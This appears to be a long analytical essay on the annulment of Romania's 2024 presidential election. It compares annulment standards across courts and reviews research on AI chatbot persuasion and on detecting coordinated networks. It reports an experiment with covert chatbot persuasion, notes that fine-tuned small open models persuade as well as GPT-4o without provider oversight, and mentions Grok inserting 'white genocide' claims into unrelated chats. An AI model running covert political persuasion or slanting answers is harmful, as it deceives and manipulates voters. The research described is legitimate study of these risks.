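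The Presidential Administration replied the next day that AUR had brought no new legal arguments. According to Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, it also conceded that the court's evidence had been "incomplete at the time of the ruling" because there had been too little time to verify it thoroughly. It said later checks had confirmed that the indications were well founded. It argued that the judges did not need to measure the campaign's impact, since a candidate polling at 3% two weeks earlier had won 23%. That argument depends on whether such a jump can prove that the campaign had an impact.

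The Administration's summary of the grounds for the annulment covered algorithms, unlabelled advertising and undeclared spending, but not Russia. Yet on 10 November Dan had named Russian influence and a wider hybrid war as reasons, alongside financial irregularities (Nunuț, 2026, *Nicușor Dan explică de ce au fost anulate alegerile prezidențiale*). On 27 November he told reporters in Brussels that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment and pointed to undeclared campaign spending (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Later that day he said the decision had not been based directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean Russia had not tried to interfere (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*).

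The two statements of 27 November are compatible, and the first agrees with Ruling 32/2024, in which the judges made no finding about Russia. The statements are hard to reconcile with what Dan had said on 10 November. Tescan (2026), in *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale*, reported that Danileț, a former judge, accused Dan of deepening the confusion. Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reported that Dan returned to the subject of Russia on 3 December, saying that Georgescu had had connections there and that the coming report would detail them.

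Simina Tănăsescu, the Constitutional Court's current president, restated the ruling's three legal grounds in April 2026 and said that the Venice Commission and the European Commission had backed them, according to Romania Insider. This overstates their support. The Venice Commission set out general standards for annulling elections, which require a fuller explanation than the Romanian judges gave, and the European Commission's case is about TikTok's conduct.

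Tănăsescu bases her defence on declassified papers that the judges already had on 6 December 2024, which showed a steep rise in popularity with no declared spending. The Presidential Administration relies partly on later checks.

### Can later findings justify an earlier decision?

If a firefighter smells smoke and breaks down a door, the smell justifies breaking in, even if there is only a burnt pan inside. A firefighter who breaks in for no reason and happens to find a fire was lucky. The owner may be grateful, but nobody would want a fire service that worked that way. If annulments are like this, the ruling has to be judged on the file the judges had, not on the later checks.

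Defenders can reply that the judges had evidence, including payments that TikTok had confirmed, posts without the required code and a declared budget of zero, and that they had to decide before the runoff. People who must act on incomplete evidence can only find out later whether their judgement was sound. If the checks had shown that the payments were invented, critics would have used that against the Court, so it seems unfair to stop defenders from citing the opposite result. Voters were also entitled to a fair election, and if the campaign distorted the first round, the rerun gave them one, even if the proof came late.

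Accepting this reply would set a bad precedent. If a court or government can complete its case afterwards, it has less reason to wait for evidence, and the people who complete the case are rarely neutral. In Romania they include the intelligence services whose papers started it and President Dan, who holds office because of the rerun and would find it very hard to conclude that it should not have happened. Later statements also don't make up for the missing hearing, because Georgescu cannot cross-examine the people who make them. The Bucharest judge who excluded the 17 statements in Potra's case faced a similar problem. Some of those statements may well be true, but admitting them would have rewarded investigators for ignoring the right to silence.

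Anyone who relies on hindsight must also accept the findings that weaken their case. Later evidence supports the claims of hidden money and fake engagement. It weakens the claim that all of it served one candidate's plan, since a rival party reportedly paid for some of the videos and the fake accounts also promoted the party AUR. Public evidence has not proved that the campaign was directed from abroad.

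So later findings cannot supply reasons the judges did not have at the time. They can help Romanians decide whether to regret the annulment, whom to prosecute, and how far to trust the same agencies next time. The Administration's concession would be easier to accept if officials had said in December 2024 that the evidence was provisional and had set a date for checking it. Having only two days may excuse an incomplete file, but it does not excuse the lack of a public account of the checks in the two years since.

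### Does it matter that the public heard a different reason?

A judge is responsible for the reasons in the judgment, not for what politicians say about it. Al Capone's conviction for tax evasion was valid even though the public cared about his other crimes. Hidden money is easier to prove than foreign control, and courts should rely on what they can prove. The two are also connected, because campaign finance rules exist partly to keep foreign money out, and officials cannot check where the money came from when a candidate declares zero spending.

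But Capone got eleven years, an unusually heavy sentence for tax offences at the time, and the judge may have had his other crimes in mind. The annulment raises the same doubt. Would the judges have cancelled a presidential election over missing labels and a false declaration of zero campaign spending if nobody had mentioned Russia? If so, they should be ready to do the same when an established party hides its payments to influencers. If not, an unproven claim helped to justify the heaviest available remedy without having to meet any standard of proof.

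The mismatch also affects whether people accept the result. Dan and the prosecutor general spoke publicly about Russia, von der Leyen spoke of foreign actors, and as late as April 2026 Romania Insider wrote that the declassified papers had revealed a Russian operation for Georgescu. Many Romanians who accepted the annulment probably did so for a reason the judges never gave. If officials had said from the start that the legal ground was hidden campaigning and that Russian involvement was suspected, they might have persuaded fewer people in December 2024, but Dan would not have had to clarify anything two years later.

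## What must be proved before an election may be annulled?

Romania's judges treated a serious violation as enough on its own to annul the election, which does not meet the outcome test. The Venice Commission calls that test the central criterion for annulment and considers an irregularity's impact more important than its gravity.

Witnesses and records can establish that a violation took place. Nobody can observe its effect on the result, because that would mean comparing the real election with one that never happened. A court can therefore reasonably want strong proof of the violation but accept weaker proof of its effect. The Venice Commission takes roughly this approach. It wants clearly established facts about the violation, but asks only whether the result could have been different without it.

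IFES, an organisation that advises on elections worldwide, describes three standards of proof in *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*. The lowest requires a claim to be more likely true than false. The middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, often means about 75% certainty. The highest, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is rare in election cases and suits accusations of crime. According to IFES, most courts require more than the lowest standard because annulment has such serious consequences. In *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, the majority of Kenya's Supreme Court put the Kenyan standard between the lowest and the highest, and kept the highest for criminal allegations.

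### How likely must the effect be?

Norway requires an effect on the result to be more likely than not. The Venice Commission puts Romania in the same group, presumably because of the article of Romanian election law that the country's judges did not apply in December 2024. Germany's constitutional judges require only "a concrete and not entirely remote possibility", judged by general life experience. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) requires even less. If officials break a rule meant to prevent manipulation and the breach concerns enough votes, the judges assume that it could have influenced the result, even without evidence of actual manipulation.

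Suppose a candidate wins by 1,000 votes, and officials left 1,500 postal ballots in an unlocked room overnight. Nobody saw an intruder, and the ballots split much as postal ballots did elsewhere. Under the Norwegian standard the election should stand, because tampering on that scale is improbable. Austrian judges would probably annul it, because the rule about locking ballots away exists to prevent tampering and the unsecured ballots outnumber the winning margin. German judges could decide either way, depending on how realistic they found the possibility of tampering.

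A strict standard for annulment leaves some false results in place, while a lenient one overturns some true ones. Courts cannot annul whenever they are in doubt, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that annulling an election over minor or purely formal irregularities may itself violate the right to free elections.

### Counting the tainted ballots

In the easiest cases, proving the violation nearly proves its effect. If officials falsify results on a large scale, little more is needed to show that the result may be wrong. During the Orange Revolution, the mass protests over Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the country's Supreme Court found widespread fraud and manipulation in the runoff that Viktor Yanukovych had officially won, and annulled it. Viktor Yushchenko won the new runoff.

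Austria's case was harder because nobody found any fraud. In the presidential runoff of 22 May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party by 30,863 votes. Under Austrian law, only district electoral boards may count postal votes, and they may not start until 9 a.m. on the day after the election. The boards include members nominated by the political parties so that rivals can watch each other. The Freedom Party's challenge described districts where staff had counted postal votes on election day or without the party nominees. After hearing witnesses, the Austrian Constitutional Court found breaches in 14 districts, according to its short account of the case.

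They then did a worst-case calculation for 11 of the districts, where the breaches concerned 77,769 postal ballots. They left out the other three because this total already far exceeded the margin. They subtracted the valid postal votes in the 11 districts from both candidates' totals and gave every tainted ballot to Hofer, including 1,979 that officials had counted as invalid.

| Step | Hofer | Van der Bellen | Lead |
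|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | 2,220,654 | 2,251,517 | Van der Bellen by 30,863 |
| Without the valid postal votes of the 11 districts | 2,186,175 | 2,210,206 | Van der Bellen by 24,031 |
| All 77,769 tainted ballots given to Hofer | 2,263,944 | 2,210,206 | Hofer by 53,738 |

The result could therefore have been different, because the tainted ballots outnumbered the winner's lead among the untainted ones.

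The judges accepted that large-scale manipulation of the postal votes in those districts was unlikely, because the figures there resembled those from other districts. No witness had noticed any sign of manipulation. Hofer had received about 45% of the valid postal votes in those districts. For him to be the true winner, around 15,400 of the 41,311 votes recorded there for Van der Bellen would have had to be altered Hofer votes.

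Van der Bellen's lawyers argued that the calculation was statistically absurd. The Austrian Constitutional Court answered that an individual can hardly ever prove tampering, and that the rules on counting protect voters against the state, which organises the election. This is a good argument where the people who could have tampered also hold the evidence. But it led the judges to discard more than 4.6 million ballots over breaches that were probably harmless. Van der Bellen also won the rerun in December 2016, which suggests that the first count was sound but does not prove it.

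His lawyers had also proposed a new vote for only the postal voters in the affected districts. The judges refused because Austrian law has no separate electoral district for postal voters.

Germany's judges had more room to limit the damage. On 26 September 2021, the day of the Berlin marathon, Berliners used five ballot papers to elect the Bundestag (the federal parliament), their state parliament and their district assemblies, and to vote in a referendum. Some polling stations ran out of ballot papers, handed out the wrong ones or closed temporarily, and some voters queued for more than an hour. The Bundestag ordered a rerun in 431 of the city's 2,256 polling districts, and the conservative CDU/CSU group went to court to seek a rerun in more of them.

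In its judgment of 19 December 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court asked whether election errors could have changed the allocation of seats (*Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts*, 2023). The judges found it likely that queues and closures had kept people from voting. The Social Democrats would have won one more seat with another 802 votes, and the judges saw a real possibility that the missing voters would have provided them. In two constituencies, the gap between the top two candidates equalled only 26% and 27% of the number of people who had not voted. A few people had voted in the Bundestag election without the right to do so, but their votes could not have changed the allocation of seats even if all had gone to the same party. The judges also used likely voting behaviour as a rough guide, whereas the Austrian judges had refused to consider what was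 probable.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a principle of minimum interference, under which a court may void a whole election only if the errors make it intolerable to keep the elected parliament. It found errors in 339 Berlin districts, about 15% of the total, and ordered a rerun in 455 after including the districts that shared a postal count. The rerun took place on 11 February 2024 (Federal Returning Officer, *2021 Bundestag election will be repeated in parts of Berlin*, 2023). Berlin's own constitutional court, however, had ordered a complete rerun of the state election, which was held alongside the 2021 Bundestag election in the same polling stations. It presumed that errors had affected 88 of the 147 seats in the state parliament. The remedies differed mainly because the possible effect on seats was so different.

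The CDU/CSU argued that there must have been further, unrecorded errors. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this because a complaint cannot succeed if nobody can establish whether an error occurred.

### When nobody can check the result

Kenya's judges counted the absence of records against the officials who should have produced them. On 11 August 2017 the chair of the electoral commission declared President Uhuru Kenyatta re-elected with 8,203,290 votes, against 6,762,224 for Raila Odinga. The law required officials to send the results form from each of 40,883 polling stations electronically to the national tallying centre, so that anyone could compare the forms with the totals. When the chair announced the winner, the commission had not received results from 11,883 stations. Four days later it admitted it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, representing up to 3.5 million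 votes.

Odinga alleged that someone had got into the commission's computer system and changed the results. On 28 August the judges ordered the commission to give his team read-only access to its servers, despite its objection that this would endanger their security. The commission then supplied access logs on a hard disk but would not disclose their source. The following afternoon it allowed partial live access, which did not include the logs. Two IT experts appointed by the judges reported that the commission was clearly reluctant to comply.

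The Supreme Court of Kenya held that the burden of proof had shifted to the commission because it kept the records. The court also drew an adverse inference, treating the commission's refusal as evidence against it. The judges accepted that outsiders had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify its own figures, but they did not decide which. Even the last possibility, which involves no fraud, was enough for them to find that the election had been neither transparent nor verifiable.

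On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two, according to the case-law database judy.legal. The majority had no evidence of illegality in the voting or in the counting at polling stations, and it called the number of votes for Kenyatta irrelevant. This test differs from the Austrian one because a serious enough breach of principle can void an election whatever the margin.

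The majority's reading of the statute is questionable. Section 83 of Kenya's Elections Act forbids courts to void an election if it followed the principles of the constitution and the law "or" if the breach did not affect the result. The majority took "or" to mean that failing either condition is enough to void an election. Read literally, though, the section protects any election that meets one of the conditions, so a challenger would have to show that the election met neither. The constitution gave the majority a better argument, because it requires a verifiable and transparent voting system. Kenyatta's side would also have been in difficulty under the literal reading, because nobody could say that the breach had not affected the result while forms were missing for more than twice as many votes as the margin.

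Ndungu (2017), in *Summarised Dissenting Opinion of Njoki Ndungu, SCJ*, began by placing the people and their will at the heart of democracy. An objection to annulment naturally starts there, because millions of Kenyans had voted lawfully and then lost their votes through the failures of officials. However, if judges could annul an election only with proof that the totals were wrong, a commission with something to hide would do best to hide all the evidence.

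Malawi's judges relied on the Kenyan ruling, according to The East African's *Malawi judges rely on Kenyan case to nullify presidential poll* (2020). In the May 2019 election, President Peter Mutharika had 1,940,709 votes (38.57%) and Lazarus Chakwera had 1,781,740 (35.41%), according to Tejan-Cole's *Malawi’s Momentous Moment*. Many result sheets had correction fluid on them. Jane Ansah, the electoral commission's chair, said that correction fluid corrects errors and can serve good purposes, as quoted in Nyasa Times' *Tippex ‘greatly undermined’ Malawi elections*. That is true, but nobody could tell an honest correction from a falsified one. On 3 February 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the election over "widespread, systematic and grave" irregularities, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Malawi court nullifies presidential vote, orders new one* (2020).

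Lawyers in the region call this a qualitative approach. A Ugandan judge quoted in the Botswana newspaper Mmegi explained that a quantitative approach suits disputes about figures, while a qualitative one suits cases where the fairness of the whole process is in question. Malawi is weaker support for the qualitative approach than it first seems. When its highest court upheld the annulment on 8 May 2020, it also held that a president needs more than half of the votes cast, according to the legal database MalawiLII. On that reading, Mutharika had not won even if every sheet was accurate.

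The Human Rights Foundation reported that Chakwera won Malawi's rerun by a sizable margin. Kenya's annulment changed less, and ISS Today's *Malawi’s court gives electoral justice in Africa a much-needed boost* (2020) described the country as having relapsed into dominance by sitting presidents.

### Why the arithmetic fails for campaigns

The Austrian calculation works because each ballot counts once. Breaches that concern 77,769 ballots can change at most 77,769 votes, and a dishonest official with an open envelope could in principle have altered each of them. The number of people who watch an illegal campaign video sets no such limit, because viewers can persuade friends who never saw it. Some viewers also can't be counted as votes gained, because they already support the candidate, don't vote, or dislike what they see.

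Suppose the margin is again 30,863 in a race between two candidates, and an illegally unlabelled video campaign has reached 5 million voters. A sensible ruling would depend on the share of viewers who switched their vote. It would take 15,432 switches to the winner, or about 0.3% of the audience, to change the result. An effect of that size is easy to imagine but too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. If judges instead treated every viewer as a tainted ballot, they would have to find that almost any popular video could have changed the result. If they required a count of changed votes, hidden campaigning could never void an election, because nobody can provide that count. IFES makes the more general point that a court needs evidence of how the interference swayed voters and whether it swayed enough of them.

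Courts sometimes annul without such a figure. The Austrian Constitutional Court's second ground for annulment in 2016 was the early release of results. From about 1 p.m. on election day, the Federal Electoral Authority had passed early results to some 20 media organisations and research institutes, which had promised in writing to publish nothing before 5 p.m. The results spread on social media anyway, along with reports that Hofer's victory was "pretty certain". The judges did not estimate how many people had changed their plans. Because the result was close and the information had spread across Austria, they assumed the information could have influenced the outcome.

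That is a narrow precedent for annulling an election over social media, because the information had come from the state. The judges held that the principle of free elections does not protect voters against purely private influence, even when it affects large numbers of people. They therefore dismissed a complaint about voters who had posted photographs of their completed ballots. On this reasoning, a network of private accounts that promoted a candidate would not breach the principle of free elections, though it might well break campaign finance rules.

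In *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, Christoph Grabenwarter (2026), who sat on the Austrian court in 2016 and later helped write the Venice Commission's report, describes how the European Court of Human Rights used that report in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about alleged Russian interference in British elections. The European Court accepted that there was credible evidence of interference but found no violation, partly because it gave the British government wide discretion over its response, given that the effects of an influence campaign are much harder to establish than errors in voting or counting. The case concerned a state's duty to protect elections, so it does not follow that uncertainty also gives a court wide discretion to annul one.

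Mexico has a stricter standard for proving campaign violations. In a 2022 case summarised by the Venice Commission, the highest chamber of the country's electoral tribunal refused to annul an election because the only fully demonstrated irregularities were the appearances of two public servants at campaign events. The judges required serious, widespread and systematic violations, fully and objectively proved, and described annulment as a last resort because it cancels the will of the voters. However, the Venice Commission lists Mexico among the countries where a possible effect on the result is enough.

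Judging a campaign by how widespread its violations were seems sensible, because investigators can establish that from records but cannot establish how many voters the violations persuaded. It is still a rough substitute for measuring influence, since thousands of unlabelled posts may have persuaded nobody, while one forged recording released on the last evening may have decided a close race.

### The Venice Commission's test

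The Venice Commission sets a high threshold for annulment. There must be genuine and objective doubts about the result, but proof of an actual effect is not required. Judges may add up many small irregularities, much as the Austrian judges added up districts. They must also be satisfied that annulment does less harm than accepting a flawed result.

In that comparison of harms, the Venice Commission lets judges consider state sovereignty and the uncertain consequences of a "hybrid attack from outside". This makes some sense, because foreign operations are designed to be hard to measure. But it gives governments a reason to allege foreign involvement whenever the domestic evidence is weak. The allowance is safe only if judges require proof of foreign involvement as strong as they would for any other violation.

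Campaign violations can justify annulment in extreme cases. The Venice Commission reasons that the campaign rules would otherwise lose their force, since a candidate could break them and keep the office. It is hard to measure how many votes such violations change, so the Commission wants judges to explain openly how they assessed the impact.

The Venice Commission separates the content of a campaign from its financing and transparency. Campaigns exist to persuade, and candidates often call each other's policy statements false. Most of these statements are value judgments, which freedom of expression protects, with exceptions such as hate speech. The Commission therefore finds it "currently hard to see" how the form or content of candidates' messages could justify annulment. To annul on that ground, a judge would have to decide which political claims were false and which voters had been deceived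 by them.

A judge can establish a breach of finance or transparency rules without ruling on the message, because bank records can reveal hidden spending and the posts themselves can reveal unlabelled advertising. These rules apply online as elsewhere, and a violation can void an election if it is significant enough that it may have influenced the outcome. The Romanian findings on hidden money and unlabelled advertising fit this category, but the finding that the campaign had misinformed voters is much harder to include, particularly as the judges identified no false statement.

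The Venice Commission says that a candidate's success online, even when a platform carries a message further than newspapers or television could, does not show that the candidate broke any spending or transparency rule. Judges also cannot assume that users' posts supporting a candidate are part of the campaign. They have to ask whether anyone broke a rule in giving or receiving the support. But the Venice Commission thinks that interference by media, private groups or foreign states can do as much damage as a breach by a candidate. Malta's constitution already lists foreign influence as a possible ground for annulment, if it may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result.

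Algorithmic amplification is a harder case because annulment must in principle rest on a violation of law. The Venice Commission wants states to make rules that stop platforms' AI systems from favouring particular candidates, but where a country has no such rule, a judge cannot normally annul an election because a ranking system favoured someone. Constitutional courts that can review the election law itself are an exception, and may annul if the law fails to regulate important aspects of the campaign. This exception is broad enough that a candidate who obeyed every existing rule could have their victory annulled because parliament left a gap in the law.

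Deepfakes do not fit these rules well either. Campaign messages are protected on the assumption that they are mostly opinions, but a forged recording of an opponent taking a bribe is a false statement of fact. If a candidate publishes it openly, the finance and transparency rules may not help, because the payment may be declared and the sponsor known. If an anonymous network publishes it, a court can look for hidden funding and missing labels, but its ruling will then depend on those violations rather than on the forgery itself.

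## Can it be shown that AI-driven influence changed a result?

Whatever standard a court sets, it needs evidence of the campaign's effect on the result. Officials publish the margin, and platforms keep records of who watched what. The share of viewers who voted differently because of the campaign is harder to measure, because ballots are secret and people often don't know what persuaded them. Researchers estimate it by giving a message to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with people who did not get it. Several teams ran such experiments with AI in 2025 and 2026.

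### What AI can do in an experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive chat moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that worked would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

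Much of the persuasive effect seems to come from facts. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion made a small, freely available model as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an influence operation would not have to rent a model from a company that might notice the operation. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were false, against an average of 16%. But telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive.

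Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, to research their topics and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

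Votes for well-known candidates are harder to move than opinions on issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the US, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. In the United States, a pro-Harris chat raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and a pro-Trump chat raised Donald Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, though Poilievre's fell to 2.5 when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts.

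Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect on candidate preference remained a month later. They also report an effect of at least 10 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, in a Massachusetts test about legalising psychedelic drugs. Most voters have presumably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, and the same may be true of an almost unknown candidate such as Georgescu.

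All of these are changes in what people said, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. The researchers asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, and conversations with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not. A campaign could therefore change an election by getting its own supporters to vote, and an opinion survey would largely miss the effect.

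### Outside the survey

The researchers in these studies paid people to take part, and no rival campaign answered the chatbot. Attention may be less of a problem than the lack of opposition, since participants in the 707-issue study could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, and they can also attack the chatbot's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased.

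Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to get closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

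The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion did have a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The chatbot rarely had an opening for hidden persuasion. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The views of those who did encounter it shifted about twice as much as those of the whole group, but this was still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.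 Users of the secretly persuasive version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The instructions were mild, the topic was a single policy, and participants knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A company that trained a model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, might have a larger effect. Still, this is the best available evidence on covert persuasion by a chatbot in ordinary use, and it suggests that the large survey effects measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. Such conversations may be rare during an election. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%.

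### What real elections have shown

There is much less evidence from real elections. Campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, but a report that an operation exists doesn't show how many votes it changed. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising before chatbots typically shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point, but that figure doesn't establish the effect of newer tools.

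Researchers can test what a platform recommends. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia to watch partisan videos and record what the app recommended next. It found a skew in the recommendations, but estimating the effect on votes would also require knowing how many real users saw similar recommendations and what those users would otherwise have done.

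Comparing countries helps a little. The Princeton political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches (2024) points out in *Călin Georgescu's unexpected rise changes Romanian politics* that Georgescu's tactics closely resembled those of Alexandr Stoianoglo, the pro-Russian candidate who lost Moldova's presidential election a few weeks earlier. The tactics may still have gained Stoianoglo votes, but they do not guarantee a win.

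Manipulation by a company is easier to spot when it is clumsy. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Anyone can look for subtler changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing its answers.

### Finding a campaign and tracing it

To estimate a campaign's effect, investigators must first decide which posts belonged to it. They usually start with a few suspicious accounts or a hashtag and look for similarities that chance would rarely produce, such as accounts posting within seconds of each other, repeating the same strings of text, or becoming active again in the same week after years of silence. They then link similar accounts into a network and look for dense clusters. Platforms can also see devices and login addresses, which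 outsiders cannot. Video is harder to match because two clips can carry the same message without sharing a word or frame.

A dense cluster of accounts shows coordination but not deception. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, noted that activists often coordinate openly, while a single fake account can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. At the time, nobody had reported an automatic way to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination. Better analysis of posting patterns may not fully solve this, because a hundred volunteers who follow a Telegram channel may post in exactly the same pattern as a hundred people paid to pose as volunteers.

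Even a low error rate can implicate many innocent people. Romania had about 8.97 million TikTok users at the start of 2024, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A detection method that wrongly flagged three in every thousand of them would mark about 27,000 innocent people, slightly more than the 25,000 accounts in the network that the Romanian intelligence service reported. Investigators don't usually scan everyone, and starting with accounts that promote one candidate reduces the number of false alarms. But the service gave no error rate for its method.

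Working out who was behind a network takes other evidence. Shared infrastructure, such as one server controlling many accounts, can reveal the operator, and payments can reveal the customer. Prosecutors have charged Bogdan Peșchir, the businessman who paid TikTok users promoting Georgescu, with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. That evidence is unusually concrete, but it identifies no one beyond Peșchir. When money passes through a middleman, investigators may not be able to identify even the person paying. Catalina Goanta, who studies influencers at Utrecht University, told Context that the organisation behind one of the paid campaigns was "completely nowhere to be found".

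Attributing an account to a foreign state requires separate evidence linking the account to its operator, the operator to the customer, and the customer to the state. The influencer campaign shows the risk of skipping a step, because it looked Russian to the Interior Ministry but tax officials reportedly traced it to the National Liberal Party.

### What outsiders can obtain from platforms

Journalists who study TikTok have to scrape it themselves or buy tools from companies that do. Researchers can also request data through TikTok's Research API or ask users to donate their viewing histories. None of these methods reveals what TikTok knows about devices, logins or the ranking of a particular video.

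Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is supposed to close that gap. It lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms if they study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, or how well a platform has reduced one. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland or the Netherlands, decides on the form of access and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can grant it or ask for changes, and mediation may follow.

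Researchers have to name the data they want, but only the platform knows what data it holds. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff, and use the Romanian election to work out what researchers should ask for. They focus on platform manipulation and hidden advertising. Earlier studies of such campaigns needed the posts, account details, links between accounts, records of likes and comments, moderation decisions and the timing of this activity.

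With that data, researchers could settle several disputes about Romania, such as how many separate accounts watched Georgescu's videos before 24 November and whether the videos spread further after bursts of fake comments. They still would not know how anyone voted. The nearest substitute might be to survey people who donate their TikTok viewing histories, though these people are probably not typical voters.

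### The Romanian arithmetic

In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, Georgescu received 2,120,404 votes, Lasconi 1,772,503 and Ciolacu 1,769,761, according to *PresidentialElection2024/AEP announces vote count completed* (Rotaru, 2024). If Georgescu, who finished 350,643 votes ahead of Ciolacu, would have come third without the influence campaign, then the campaign changed the result by keeping Ciolacu out of the runoff.

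How many votes Georgescu would have had to lose to miss the runoff depends on where they would have gone. If the campaign's recruits would otherwise have stayed at home or backed a lower-placed candidate, he would have had to lose 350,644. If they would otherwise have split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, losing 232,849 would have been enough, because each lost vote would have gone to one of those rivals. If they would all have voted for Ciolacu, he would have had to lose about 348,000, since he would still have had to fall below Lasconi.

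The number of voters the campaign reached is much less certain. Romania has roughly 16 million adults, according to *TikTok in Romania* (Munger 2024), so the 8.97 million TikTok users equal about 56% of that number. If voters used TikTok at the same rate, about 5 million of the 9.2 million people who cast valid votes were on it. This is a generous upper limit on the campaign's reach, because it counts teenage users as adults and assumes that all 5 million saw the campaign before the vote, although the big surge in views came afterwards.

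The table shows what share of the voters reached would have had to vote for Georgescu because of the campaign.

| Voters reached before the vote | Recruits taken evenly from Lasconi and Ciolacu (232,849) | Recruits who would have abstained or backed lower-placed candidates (350,644) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| 2 million | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| 1 million | 23.3% | 35.1% |

If the campaign reached 5 million voters, an effect of 1 percentage point would have brought Georgescu 50,000 votes, well short of even the lowest threshold. That is about the effect hidden chatbot persuasion achieved, and the upper end for ordinary political advertising. The American chatbot effects of 1.4 to 2.1 points would have brought him about 70,000 to 105,000 votes, also too few. The Canadian effects of 5.0 to 7.2 points would have brought him 250,000 to 360,000, which could have been enough. If the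 campaign reached 2 million voters, no effect on vote choice that Lin and colleagues measured in either country would have been enough.

Those effects came from conversations with a chatbot, and nobody has shown that Georgescu's supporters used one. Short videos are probably less persuasive per viewing, much as a 200-word AI-written message was less persuasive than a conversation with the same model. But people may have seen dozens of videos over a month and then talked about them with friends who had not seen them. Georgescu was nearly unknown, so the campaign could introduce him to voters as well as argue for him, which makes an effect that large plausible. He may also have gained votes through turnout. Pieńkowski (2024), in *Surprise Winners Move to Second Round of Romania's Presidential Election*, writes that Georgescu won over previously passive young voters.

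So the campaign could have put Georgescu in the runoff only if it reached most voters on TikTok and moved them several times further than ordinary advertising does, or reached fewer and moved them even further. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. This arithmetic alone might satisfy Germany's standard for annulment, but probably not Norway's stricter one.

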